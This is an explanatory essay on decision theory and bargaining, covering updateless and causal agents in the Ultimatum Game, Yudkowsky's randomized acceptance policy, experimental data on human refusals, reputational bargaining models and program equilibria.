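An updateless Responder does much better against a causal or evidential Proposer. It compares policies of the form "accept *k* dollars or more and refuse anything less". The Proposer simulates the Responder's answer to every possible offer and makes the lowest offer the Responder would accept, so each policy earns the Responder *k* dollars. The best policy is to refuse anything below $9. The Proposer can then get $1 by offering $9 or nothing by offering less, so it offers $9. An evidential Proposer makes the same offer as a causal one because it has already learned the Responder's policy from the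 simulation, so its own offer is no further evidence about that policy.

| Proposer | Responder | Offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | CDT or EDT | $1 | $9 | $1 |
| Logical | CDT or EDT | $1 | $9 | $1 |
| Any of these | TDT | $1 | $9 | $1 |
| CDT or EDT | Updateless | $9 | $1 | $9 |
| Logical | Updateless | No derived solution | – | – |

### Why the Responder has to be updateless

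TDT is a logical theory, but a TDT Responder does no better than a causal one. It updates on the offer before it chooses, so when offered $1, it compares $1 with nothing and accepts. The Proposer foresees this and offers $1. A TDT Proposer does not have this weakness, since it moves first and has no offer to update on.

An updateless Responder refuses $1 even after seeing the offer, because refusing is part of the policy that leads Proposers to offer $9. An FDT Responder does the same.

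As with the car, refusing low offers pays only if the other side is likely enough to foresee it. Here the chance must be above one in nine, because refusing earns $9 if the other side foresees it and nothing otherwise, while accepting everything earns $1. One reader of the forum post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* asked whether anyone should refuse one cent from an anonymous stranger they will never meet again. An updateless agent should refuse if the stranger chose the offer by predicting what such an agent would accept, but should take the cent if the stranger would have offered it to anybody.

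### Two logical agents

When both players are logical agents, the Proposer can also use the reasoning that earned the Responder $9. If the Proposer gives in to a demand for $9, the Responder has a reason to make that demand. The Proposer might therefore adopt a policy of never offering more than $1, in which case both players get nothing if the Responder holds out for $9. Neither agent can commit "logically first", as Yudkowsky puts it, and nobody has derived a solution from the principles of any plausible logical decision theory.

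*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* tries to justify an equal split by symmetry. It argues that you might have been either player and that the other player probably reasons as you do. You should therefore adopt the policy "offer $5 and refuse anything less than $5", because the other player will adopt it too and you will never get nothing.

However, if the players care only about their average winnings, symmetry does not favour $5. If both players offer *k* dollars and accept *k* or more, each gets 10 − *k* as Proposer and *k* as Responder, which averages $5 whatever *k* is. Players who dislike risk would prefer the equal split, but only if they choose their policy as though they did not yet know their role. A car seller who has never been a buyer may see no reason to choose that way.

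### Accepting low offers some of the time

Yudkowsky has suggested an informal answer that assumes a fair point instead of deriving one. Suppose the Responder considers $5 fair, perhaps because it is the Shapley value, but is unsure whether the Proposer agrees. If the Responder refused every offer below $5, both agents could end up with nothing just because the Proposer considered $4.99 fair. If it accepted every offer, the Proposer would have a reason to offer only $1. The Responder can instead accept offers below $5 with a probability low enough that the Proposer has no reason to make them.

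If the Responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars with probability *p*, the Proposer can expect *p* × (10 − *q*). Offering $5 earns the Proposer a certain $5. A lower offer earns no more than that as long as

*p* ≤ 5 / (10 − *q*).

At exactly this limit, the Proposer would be indifferent between offering $5 and offering less. To give the Proposer a reason to offer $5, the Responder must accept slightly less often. Yudkowsky does this by raising the fraction to a power just above one:

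*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

The Responder always accepts an offer of $5 or more. If the Proposer offers a smaller amount, *q*, its expected gain in dollars is 5 × (5 / (10 − *q*))^0.01, which is below $5 and falls as the offer falls.

| Offer | Chance that the Responder accepts | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.991 | $3.33 |
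| $3 | 71.2% | $4.983 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.977 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.971 | $0.55 |

The policy is unexploitable in the sense that no Proposer who predicts it can profit by demanding more than the fair point. It also loses little to rejected offers when the players nearly agree on what is fair. A Responder whose fair point is $5 accepts an offer of $4.99 about 99.8% of the time.

The players lose more money on average when they disagree more. After an offer of $4, they together expect $8.32 of the $10, so the outcome falls inside the Pareto boundary. Yudkowsky proposed the policy after the researcher Stuart Armstrong proved that any bargaining solution that always reaches the boundary sometimes gives agents an incentive to lie about their preferences. The small exponent keeps the loss close to the minimum needed to discourage low offers.

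The small exponent also gives the Proposer very little incentive to offer $5. By offering $4 instead, the Proposer loses less than one cent on average, while the Responder loses $1.67. A Proposer with even a mild wish to see the Responder do worse would offer less than $5. With an exponent of 2, the Responder would accept $4 only 69% of the time, so the Proposer would expect $4.17 and have a much stronger reason to offer $5, but honest disagreements about fairness would destroy more of the money.

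The method also needs a random draw whose outcome the Proposer cannot predict. If the Proposer could predict each outcome as well as the probabilities, it would offer $1 whenever the Responder was going to accept it.

A more basic limitation is that the formula does not establish $5 as the fair offer. A Responder who considered $9 fair could replace the 5 in the fraction with 1, the amount left for the Proposer, and accept $5 only about 20% of the time. The Proposer would then offer $9, because it would keep a certain $1 instead of the $0.98 it could expect from offering $5. A reader of *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* who derived the same upper limit on *p* pointed out that Responders could use it to enforce almost any split. The reader compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with demanding more than half as the equivalent of defecting.

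Yudkowsky answers that the Proposer should protect its own fair point in the same way. Suppose the Responder accepts only $9. If the Proposer offers $9 with probability *x* and $1 otherwise, the Responder expects 9*x*, which is less than $5 if *x* is below 5/9, or about 55.6%. In Yudkowsky's example, the Proposer offers $9 half the time, so the Responder expects $4.50 and would have done better to consider $5 fair. The Proposer expects only $0.50, so protecting its fair point leaves it with little when the players disagree this much.

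If both players use this method and both consider $5 fair, neither can gain by claiming that a larger share is fair, and they divide the money without refusals. But each player must start with a division it considers fair and be able to predict how the other will respond to other divisions.

### How people answer low offers

Human Responders often refuse money. The acceptance rates on Yudkowsky's page come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015), a study of 306 students at California State University San Marcos. Each student saw 20 offers for dividing $10, four each of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. The students were told that each offer came from a different earlier participant.

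They also took a 17-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. The 96 students who got at least five questions right formed the high-scoring group.

The expected gain from each offer is its acceptance rate multiplied by what the Proposer would keep. Yudkowsky estimated the high scorers' rates from a graph, so their figures are approximate.

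| Offer | Acceptance under Yudkowsky's policy | Acceptance by all students | Proposer's gain, all students | Acceptance by high scorers | Proposer's gain, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

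Against the average student, a Proposer earns the most by offering $5, but only six cents more than by offering $4. If the students had accepted $4 offers 80% of the time instead of 79%, the two offers would have earned the same. Against the high scorers, offering $4 earns $0.57 more than offering $5. A Proposer could therefore exploit the high scorers, as a group, by offering them less than an equal split.

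Below $4, the students refused much more often than Yudkowsky's policy requires. Their refusals left the Proposer with roughly the amount offered, for example $3.15 on average after an offer of $3. Yudkowsky suggests that refusing this often could make sense if some Responders are "doves" who accept low offers readily. Suppose most Responders accept $3 with 70% probability, giving the Proposer $4.90 on average, and doves accept it with 90% probability, giving the Proposer $6.30. If more than 1 in 14 Responders are doves, a Proposer who cannot tell them apart does better by offering $3 than $5. If the other Responders used the formula above instead, about 1 dove in 78 Responders would be enough.

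There is only weak evidence that people who think harder behave more like causal agents. Test scores explained only about 2% of the variation in the students' decisions. High scorers accepted offers of every size more often, including equal ones, so Calvillo and Burgeno suggest that they may just have understood the game better. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) found a stronger relationship, but only for unequal offers. Participants accepted 98% of equal splits but only 45% of offers of three-tenths, 17% of offers of a fifth and 11% of offers of a tenth.

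The rates also depend on the experiment. In another study by Calvillo and Burgeno, 184 students from the same university each received a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted, twice the rate among students who saw 20 offers. In both studies, the researchers paid only a random subset of the students according to their decisions, and more than 80% of the students were women.

### What refusals can reveal about decision theory

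These refusals are hard to explain if the Responder understands the game, follows CDT and wants only money. But a causal agent who would pay $2 to avoid being treated unfairly, or to punish a greedy stranger, has a good reason to refuse $2. The Proposers' behaviour is even less informative about whether people follow CDT, because a selfish causal Proposer who knew the acceptance rates above would also offer $4 or $5.

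An experiment that changed the Proposer's options narrows the possible explanations. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that people refused the same offer at different rates depending on what else the Proposer could have offered. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, give the rates for a split that favoured the Proposer:

| The Proposer's other option | Responders who refused the unequal split |
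|---|---|
| An equal split | 44.4% |
| None | 18% |
| An even more unequal split | 8.9% |

If the Responders had disliked only the unequal result, they would have refused equally often in all three cases. A logical Responder would treat the cases differently, because refusing can discourage low offers when the Proposer could have offered more but achieves nothing when the Proposer had no better option. Yudkowsky takes the Responders' behavior as a sign that people act like algorithms that account for other algorithms reasoning about them.

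But people who want to punish unkind choices would also produce this pattern, because offering a small share is unkind only if the Proposer could have offered a larger one. And 18% of Responders refused even when the Proposer had no choice, which a logical Responder who cared only about money would never do. Nicklisch and Wolff conclude that both the Proposer's intentions and a dislike of inequality matter.

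Their own experiment, with 153 pairs of participants in Bonn, measured how severely people punish. A Responder who refused an offer kept a fixed fraction of it and chose how much of the remaining money the Proposer received. Harsher punishment cost the Responder nothing extra, yet many Responders left the Proposer with more after a better offer. Yudkowsky's policy also gives the Proposer more after a better offer, but so would a Responder who just wanted the punishment to fit the offence.

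A more direct test would vary how well the Proposer could predict the Responder while keeping the offer and its alternatives the same. A logical Responder who cared only about money would refuse more often when the Proposer could predict better, while someone who refused only out of resentment at low offers would have no reason to change.

Yudkowsky accepts that the participants did not know each other's algorithms, and so perhaps should not have behaved like logical agents that know them. He suggests that people may have evolved an instinct for a logical equilibrium, or may have learned what to expect from the people they usually meet. Either way, the participants may not have reasoned like logical agents themselves, so their answers are poor evidence about which theory is rational.

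### A seller who profits from causal buyers

The causal Responder does badly in the Ultimatum Game, but it still gains $1. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which a causal agent makes a choice that loses money on average, even though it could walk away.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer purchases therefore contains $3 with a probability of only 25%, and the purchase is worth

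0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Evidential and logical agents decline to buy. A causal buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities it assigns to the seller's having predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. It then believes that the first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. Buying that box appears to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the causal buyer buys it, although immediately afterwards it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

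The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose she made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal buyer foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers, but on Monday it cannot commit to refusing on Tuesday.

Evidential agents avoid this trap but still accept $1 in the Ultimatum Game. The buyer's choice is evidence about what the boxes contain because it cannot see into them, whereas the Responder has already seen the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that EDT has a similar inconsistency in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box before looking, but it takes both after looking.

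### Can a causal buyer escape by being unpredictable?

The seller needs only a small advantage over chance, which weakens the possible objection from a defender of CDT that nobody could predict a rational buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The causal buyer expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses about $0.05 on average. It is feasible to predict many people this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost.

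Tossing a coin that the seller could not predict would defeat the original scheme, because the buyer would choose the full box half the time and gain $0.50 on average. However, CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin. The buyer considers it only when both boxes look equally good, and an extra cent in one could break the tie. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then lose money, so the causal buyer chooses a box without it and remains predictable.

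Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changes to CDT. A causal agent that followed the policy it would have committed to on Monday would not pay the $0.20, but it would still buy a box in the one-day version of the sale. An agent could instead consider several probability distributions for the boxes' contents and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. It would then decline to buy but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This seems the more promising change for someone who wants to keep the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, although it gives up the usual assumption that an agent has a single set of probabilities.

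The statistician Radford Neal defends CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person deciding cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. Their choice might therefore cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so CDT recommends taking only that box. If the predictor relies on several imperfect simulations, choosing at random between one box and two may be best.

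This argument concerns Newcomb's problem and does not help the causal buyer. A seller who is right 75% of the time, or even 55%, could rely on statistical patterns in people's behaviour without simulating anyone. Neal agrees that such patterns can yield moderately accurate predictions, and holds that a rational person takes both boxes when predictions are made this way. A buyer who knows the seller works this way has no reason to think they are a simulation.

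Neal's reasoning could give a causal Responder in the Ultimatum Game a reason to refuse a low offer, even if it doesn't choose a policy the way an updateless agent does. If the Proposer tests possible offers on a simulation, a Responder who sees an offer of $1 might be that simulation. Refusing could then cause the Proposer to offer the real Responder more, which gives the causal Responder a reason to refuse if it cares about the real Responder's winnings. If the Proposer instead predicted the answer by proof or from past behaviour, the causal Responder would have no such reason and would take the $1.

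## An opponent whose demand never changes

Suppose a Proposer with $10 to divide faces a machine instead of a person. The machine's code rejects every offer below $9, and nothing the Proposer does will change it. Offering $9 leaves the Proposer with $1, and offering less leaves both sides with nothing.

A causal Proposer offers $9, because the code is already in place and $1 is better than nothing. An evidential Proposer does the same, and so does a TDT Proposer that has already learned what the code does. An updateless Proposer also considers why the machine was built. If people build such machines because Proposers give in to them, a policy of giving in leads people to build more of them.

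### The machine and the field

Yudkowsky contrasts the machine with a field that yields little grain. A farmer who hoped for five sacks and got one gains nothing by leaving that sack to rot. Nobody chose the field's yield, and the soil does not respond to what the farmer would accept, so refusing the grain cannot improve the next harvest. The machine's code does not respond either, but the person who wrote it could have picked a different number, and may have chosen $9 after working out what Proposers would do.

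Yudkowsky therefore advises offering $9 to a designed machine in the Ultimatum Game no more than 55% of the time. This is just under the limit of 5/9, at which the machine would average the fair point of $5. If the builder could get $5 by bargaining in person, the builder gains $4 by sending the machine when Proposers always give in, but loses five cents on average when they give in 55% of the time. For a fixed demand of *D* dollars, the limit is 5/*D*, which is 71% for a demand of $7 and 83% for $6.

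The same limit applies to an agent that can rewrite itself. If Proposers gave more to simple programs than to agents that reason, a reasoning agent would gain by turning itself into a simple program that accepts only $9, so an equilibrium in which everyone settles for $5 could not last.

A Proposer who resists the machine expects $0.55 instead of $1. That loss is worth accepting only if resisting discourages enough other people from building machines, and it cannot discourage a builder who has no idea what Proposers will do.

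### When only some opponents are fixed

A Proposer may not know whether an opponent who demands $9 would have done so regardless of the Proposer's policy. As an illustration, suppose a share *r* of opponents always demand $9, while the rest foresee the policy and demand whatever earns them the most.

If the Proposer always gives in, the flexible opponents demand $9 too, so the Proposer earns $1 from everyone. If the Proposer gives in just under 5/9 of the time, the flexible opponents settle for $5. The Proposer then earns about $0.56 from each fixed opponent and $5 from each flexible one, for an average of

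0.56*r* + 5(1 − *r*).

Always giving in is better only if *r* exceeds 0.9.

| Share of fixed opponents | Always give in | Give in 5/9 of the time | Never give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $1.00 | $4.56 | $4.50 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.56 | $0.00 |

With a fair point of $5, the threshold always equals the share that the fixed opponents demand. It is 0.9 here because they demand $9, and it would be 0.7 if they demanded $7. Greedier demands are worth resisting even when more of the people making them can't be influenced, because giving in leaves so little.

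A machine counts as a flexible opponent here if someone built it expecting Proposers to give in, even though its code can no longer change. If Proposers had followed a different policy, its builder would have bargained for $5. A Proposer who could reliably identify the fixed opponents would give in to all of them and gain another $0.44 from each.

The doves of the Ultimatum Game, who readily accept low offers, create the reverse problem. In Yudkowsky's example, a $3 offer earns the Proposer more than an equal split if more than 1 in 14 Responders are doves. The threshold is this low because offering $3 to the other Responders earns the Proposer, on average, only ten cents less than an equal split. If those others accepted $3 45% of the time, the average among Calvillo and Burgeno's students, more than 59% of Responders would have to be doves.

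### Whether to look behind the demand

Proponents of logical decision theory disagree about how much the origin of a demand should matter. Some would ignore it and treat a stone with "$9" painted on it exactly like a person who insists on $9, giving in with a probability below 5/9. Nobody could then gain by making their own demand unchangeable or by having a stone make it for them, and the Proposer would not have to investigate where any stone came from.

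Some opponents' demands are fixed for reasons that have nothing to do with predicting the other side's response. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or a charging animal that cannot model the driver's thoughts. A farmer who ignored how such a demand came to be fixed would leave the grain in the field almost half the time and gain nothing by it.

Others would therefore ask why the stone is there. They would swerve to avoid a stone that came loose by itself, but not one that somebody rolled down the hill because drivers swerve. This holds even if the person who rolled it expected only that some drivers would swerve and made no prediction about this particular driver.

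But if origins matter, agents have an incentive to look like stones. They could disguise a demand as part of nature, or avoid modelling other people so that nobody could accuse them of anticipating a surrender. They could also send a messenger. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) gives the example of a manager who sends an employee to deliver a demand. The employee is as inflexible as the machine, because he has no authority to negotiate and cannot report back before a deal.

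One reply is that the real opponent is the manager, who chose to send an employee without authority and will collect whatever the employee obtains, so the Proposer should respond to the manager's reasons. An agent that permanently rewrites itself is similar, since its earlier self chose the demand. This reply works when the Proposer can find out who is behind the demand, but a good disguise would prevent that.

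The Proposer can also choose one policy for all stones that look alike. The calculation above then applies, with *r* as the share of potential opponents who would have presented such a stone under any policy. Almost none of the boulders on a mountain road are there because drivers swerve, so drivers should always swerve. Very few machines that demand $9 of a $10 prize arise by accident, so a Proposer should usually resist them. Evidence about a stone's origin is more useful the harder it is to fake, and without it the Proposer has to rely on these proportions.

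A demand is also not natural just because the person making it never thinks about other people. If people who insist on $9 prosper, others may copy them or inherit the habit without predicting anything. Giving in would still increase the number of people who insist on $9, but by ordinary causation, which even a causal agent could take into account if it expected to meet them again.

A demander can apply the same reasoning to the Proposer's policy of refusal and treat it as a fixed position that someone chose on purpose. This can start a race to commit first.

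### Obstinate bargainers in economics

Economists have studied the incentive to appear stubborn without any new decision theory. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, trace this work to a 1991 result by Roger Myerson. In Myerson's model, two players take turns making offers until they agree. One of them has a small chance of being an "insistent type", who always demands the same share and never accepts less. If both players are patient, the player who might be insistent gets almost all of the insistent type's share, even when they are not insistent.

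This happens because a rational player can imitate the insistent type. The other player will hold out only if they expect the demand to soften soon. Each time it does not soften, they become more confident that it never will, and eventually they give in. If the players can make offers often enough, they do so almost immediately.

Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) extended the idea to the case where either player might be obstinate. Rational players on both sides then imitate obstinate ones. A player who changes their demand reveals that they are rational, and their opponent, who might still be obstinate, has no reason to budge. As a result, softening a demand is practically the same as conceding when offers are frequent, as Abreu and Gul prove. The bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other to concede.

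Suppose the players demand shares *a* and *b* of the money, which add up to more than 1. Player 1 gets 1 − *b* by conceding, or *a* if Player 2 concedes first, which is *a* + *b* − 1 more. Let *ρ*₁ be the rate at which Player 1 discounts the future and *λ*₂ the rate at which Player 2 concedes. For each unit of time that Player 1 waits, they lose *ρ*₁(1 − *b*) from the delay and expect to gain *λ*₂(*a* + *b* − 1) from Player 2 conceding.

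In equilibrium these must be equal. If waiting were worth more, Player 1 would never concede, and if it were worth less, Player 1 would concede immediately. Setting them equal gives

*λ*₂ = *ρ*₁(1 − *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The formula for *λ*₁ is the same with the players swapped. Player 2's rate depends on Player 1's impatience because it must keep Player 1 indifferent. Player 2 concedes more slowly when their own demand, *b*, is higher.

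Only rational players concede, so each player looks more likely to be obstinate the longer they hold out. If a player is obstinate with probability *z* at the start and concedes at rate *λ*, the other player becomes certain that they are obstinate at time −ln(*z*)/*λ*. In equilibrium, both players must reach certainty at the same moment. If Player 2 became certain first, they would concede immediately if rational. Player 1 would foresee this and stop conceding just before, which contradicts the constant rate.

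### What the delay costs

In the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) points out that if the players are identical, neither concedes at the start. A rational player is indifferent between waiting and conceding, so they expect to get only what they would by conceding immediately. If both demand $7 of the $10, each can expect $3.

The table gives more examples for identical players who discount the future at 10% a day and each have a 1% chance of being obstinate.

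| Each side's demand | Chance of conceding per day | Rational players stop conceding after | Each rational player expects | Loss from the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | 23 days | $4 | $2 |
| $7 | 7.5% | 61 days | $3 | $4 |
| $9 | 1.25% | 368 days | $1 | $8 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from delay, since permanent deadlock occurs only when both players are obstinate, which happens once in 10,000 games. If obstinate players were a hundred times rarer, the contest would last twice as long, but a rational player's expected payoff would stay the same.

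The loss shrinks if players can also imitate someone more moderate. Suppose one player demands $5 and the other $9, and each still has a 1% chance of being obstinate. The moderate player concedes at a rate of 12.5% a day and the greedy one at 2.5%, so the moderate player's reputation for obstinacy grows five times as fast. For both reputations to reach certainty at the same time, the greedy player must have a 97.5% chance of conceding at the start. The moderate player therefore expects $4.90. The greedy player, if rational, expects the $5 it would get by conceding, so it gains nothing by demanding $9.

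Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate players become rare, if there are enough different kinds of them to imitate. Equally patient players then each get half, while a player who discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets a third. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers predicts the same shares for players who know that neither is obstinate. But Sanktjohanser notes that if obstinate players demand only $4, $6 or $8, rational players end up with $4 each, however rare the obstinate ones are.

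### Why people give in to obstinate players

The rational players in these models treat an obstinate opponent as causal agents treat the $9 machine. They concede as soon as they are certain that the other side is obstinate, which makes obstinacy worth imitating. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that this changes when players have a better alternative. Fanning and Wolitzky describe the case in which each player can walk away with more than an obstinate opponent would leave them. Nobody would then concede to an obstinate player, so nobody imitates one, and two rational players agree immediately.

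A policy of usually refusing fixed demands would also make it unprofitable to imitate a machine that makes them. Players with a good alternative refuse because they earn more by refusing at the time, and anyone who knows about the alternative can foresee this. But the logical agent loses money whenever it refuses a real machine's demand, so it needs opponents who can predict that it will refuse anyway.

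It is also likely to meet some real ones. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi modelled a population in which calculating players receive a small payoff penalty for their sophistication. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, that penalty is enough to guarantee that some inflexible players survive in every evolutionarily stable population. For each inflexible type that demands a share *a*, there must also be one that demands 1 − *a*. A population with people who insist on $9 would therefore also contain people who insist on only $1. These people discourage higher demands, because a newcomer who insisted on $9.50 would reach no deal with them.

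### Stubborn players who choose their demand

In Abreu and Gul's model, obstinate players don't choose their demands. The 2025 version of Sanktjohanser's *Optimally Stubborn* studies stubborn players who do choose, knowing that they will be unable to back down. A political leader who would suffer serious political damage at home for retreating from a public demand is in this position. In this model, both sides make their demands simultaneously, without knowing whether the other is stubborn.

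This change removes the definite prediction. When stubborn players are rare, the amount each side expects in a symmetric equilibrium can be anything from nothing to half of the money. If the two sides may behave differently, any division is possible, because one can demand *a* while the other demands 1 − *a*.

In one of Sanktjohanser's examples, each player has a 10% chance of being stubborn and is otherwise rational. Both kinds choose at random between demanding a third of the money and demanding four-fifths, or $3.33 and $8 if they are dividing $10. If both ask for $3.33, they average $5 each. If only one asks for $8, that player concedes immediately 72% of the time. If both ask for $8, a rational player expects only $2. Overall, a rational player expects $3.71 and a stubborn one $3.62, so more than a quarter of the money is lost on average.

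Players don't switch to asking for $5 because, in this equilibrium, everyone would take an unexpected demand as proof that the player can back down, and so would refuse to concede to it. This threat has no effect on Abreu and Gul's obstinate players, who make the same demand whatever others conclude from it. Sanktjohanser's stubborn players choose their demand, so the threat can keep them at either one. If a few players also automatically insist on half, then as inflexible players of every kind become rare, the equilibria in which both kinds of player make the same demands all converge on an equal split.

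Being unable to back down can also be a reason to ask for less. This matters to anyone thinking of building the $9 machine, since two such machines would never reach a deal. In another equilibrium, half the players are stubborn and ask for $3.33, while rational players ask for $8. A rational player who meets a stubborn one concedes at once, so delay occurs only when two rational players meet. As the share of stubborn players approaches 100%, symmetric equilibria lead either to an immediate equal split or to payoffs close to zero.

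### People who imitate a robot

Experiments confirm that many people will pretend to be stubborn if they have someone to imitate. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) ran Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory with some computer players that never changed their demands, and human players copied those demands. Fanning and Wolitzky add that many other players still asked for an equal split and that agreements took longer than the theory predicts.

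In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) measured how much of the apparent obstinacy was imitation. Students in Oslo and Copenhagen took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, they knew that a quarter of their opponents would be robots that insisted on 70%. In some, they could also walk away with a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30% the robots would leave them.

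| Sessions | Students whose first demand was above two-thirds |
|---|---|
| Robots, no option to walk away | About 45% |
| Robots, option to walk away | 13% |
| No robots, no option to walk away | 11% |
| No robots, option to walk away | 10% |

Greedy demands made little sense when the other side could walk away. From how often students made them anyway, Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10–13% of the students were truly obstinate. They estimate that another 33–36% were imitators, who demanded 70% only when there were robots to copy and their opponents had no good alternative. Without robots, the option to walk away made almost no difference to demands, probably because the students had no shared idea of what an obstinate opponent would ask for.

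These estimates allow a rough comparison with the calculation for fixed opponents. The robots and the truly obstinate students together made up about a third of all opponents, well below the 70% at which always giving in to a demand for 70% would be the better policy. But the students changed opponents at random after every game, so one person's refusals could do little to influence later opponents' demands.

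The option to walk away did not make bargaining more efficient overall. It led to faster agreements, but students walked away more often than selfish players would have, and each time they did, each side got a third of the money and the remaining third was lost. Even in games between two humans, responders walked away immediately in 16–18% of matches. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this largely to a sense of fairness, since some students gave up money to avoid accepting an unequal split.

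## Two agents that disagree about the fair split

Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games establishes which deals programs can enforce on each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it for any number of players. A program equilibrium can produce a given set of payoffs if and only if some combination of strategies produces them and each player gets at least its minimax value, which is the most it can get when the others choose their strategies to minimize its payoff.

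*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example that shows how little this rules out. Alice and Bob know each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With Alice's payoff first, the totals are (8, 8) if both always defect and (12, 12) if both always cooperate. If Alice always cooperates and Bob defects once, the totals are (9, 14).

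Each player's minimax value is 8, because a player who always defects gets at least that much. If Bob can also defect at random, the Pareto boundary is a straight line from (12, 12) to (8, 14⅔), and Bob gains two-thirds of a point for each point Alice loses. The other half of the boundary is the mirror image. Every deal on this stretch of the boundary can be a program equilibrium, and so can every possible deal inside the boundary that gives both players at least 8.

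Using less brittle programs than CliqueBot does not narrow the choice much. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem for programs that simulate each other, provided that each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the players' moves. This condition holds here because cooperating always gives the other player 3 and lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 2.

With so many equilibria, each player can aim at a different one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing. If each assistant thinks the other's program will probably yield to a firm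 demand, each does best in expectation by insisting on its own person's favourite slot, and the meeting never takes place.

### Accepting less only if the other side also gets less

Suppose Alice reads Bob's code and finds that he will agree only to (9, 14). Accepting would earn her one point more than mutual defection would, but Yudkowsky considers it obvious that she should refuse, for the same reason that an updateless Responder refuses $1.

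The case is harder if Bob sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair and that Alice's proposal of (12, 12) favours her too much. (Yudkowsky's figures are approximate, since with these payoffs Bob can get at most 12⅔ when Alice gets 11, but this does not affect the argument.) If each refuses any deal they think is unfair, they end up at (8, 8). If Alice accepts (11, 13), other agents have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness like Bob's.

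Yudkowsky's proposal takes each agent's fair point as given. An agent may accept a deal that is worse for it than its fair point, but only if the other side also gets less than it would at that point. Alice can therefore accept (10, 11), because Bob gets 11 instead of the 12 he would get at her fair point. Bob can accept it too, because Alice gets 10 instead of the 11 she would get at his. Neither has profited from the disagreement, and both do better than they would at (8, 8).

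A second part of the rule is that, if bargaining fails, an agent should end up below the disagreement outcome only if its opponent does too. This rules out giving in to blackmail.

To find a deal such as (10, 11), each agent can prepare a descending schedule of offers that starts at its fair point. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the agent's own payoff first. Each step costs the agent two points and the other side one. The schedule can stop well before the disagreement outcome if the deals become too lopsided, and the agent then falls back on that outcome. Applying the same ratio to Alice and Bob leads to exactly the deal described above:

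| Deals on Alice's schedule (Alice, Bob) | Deals on Bob's schedule (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|
| (12, 12) | (11, 13) |
| (11, 11½) | (10½, 12) |
| (10, 11) | (10, 11) |

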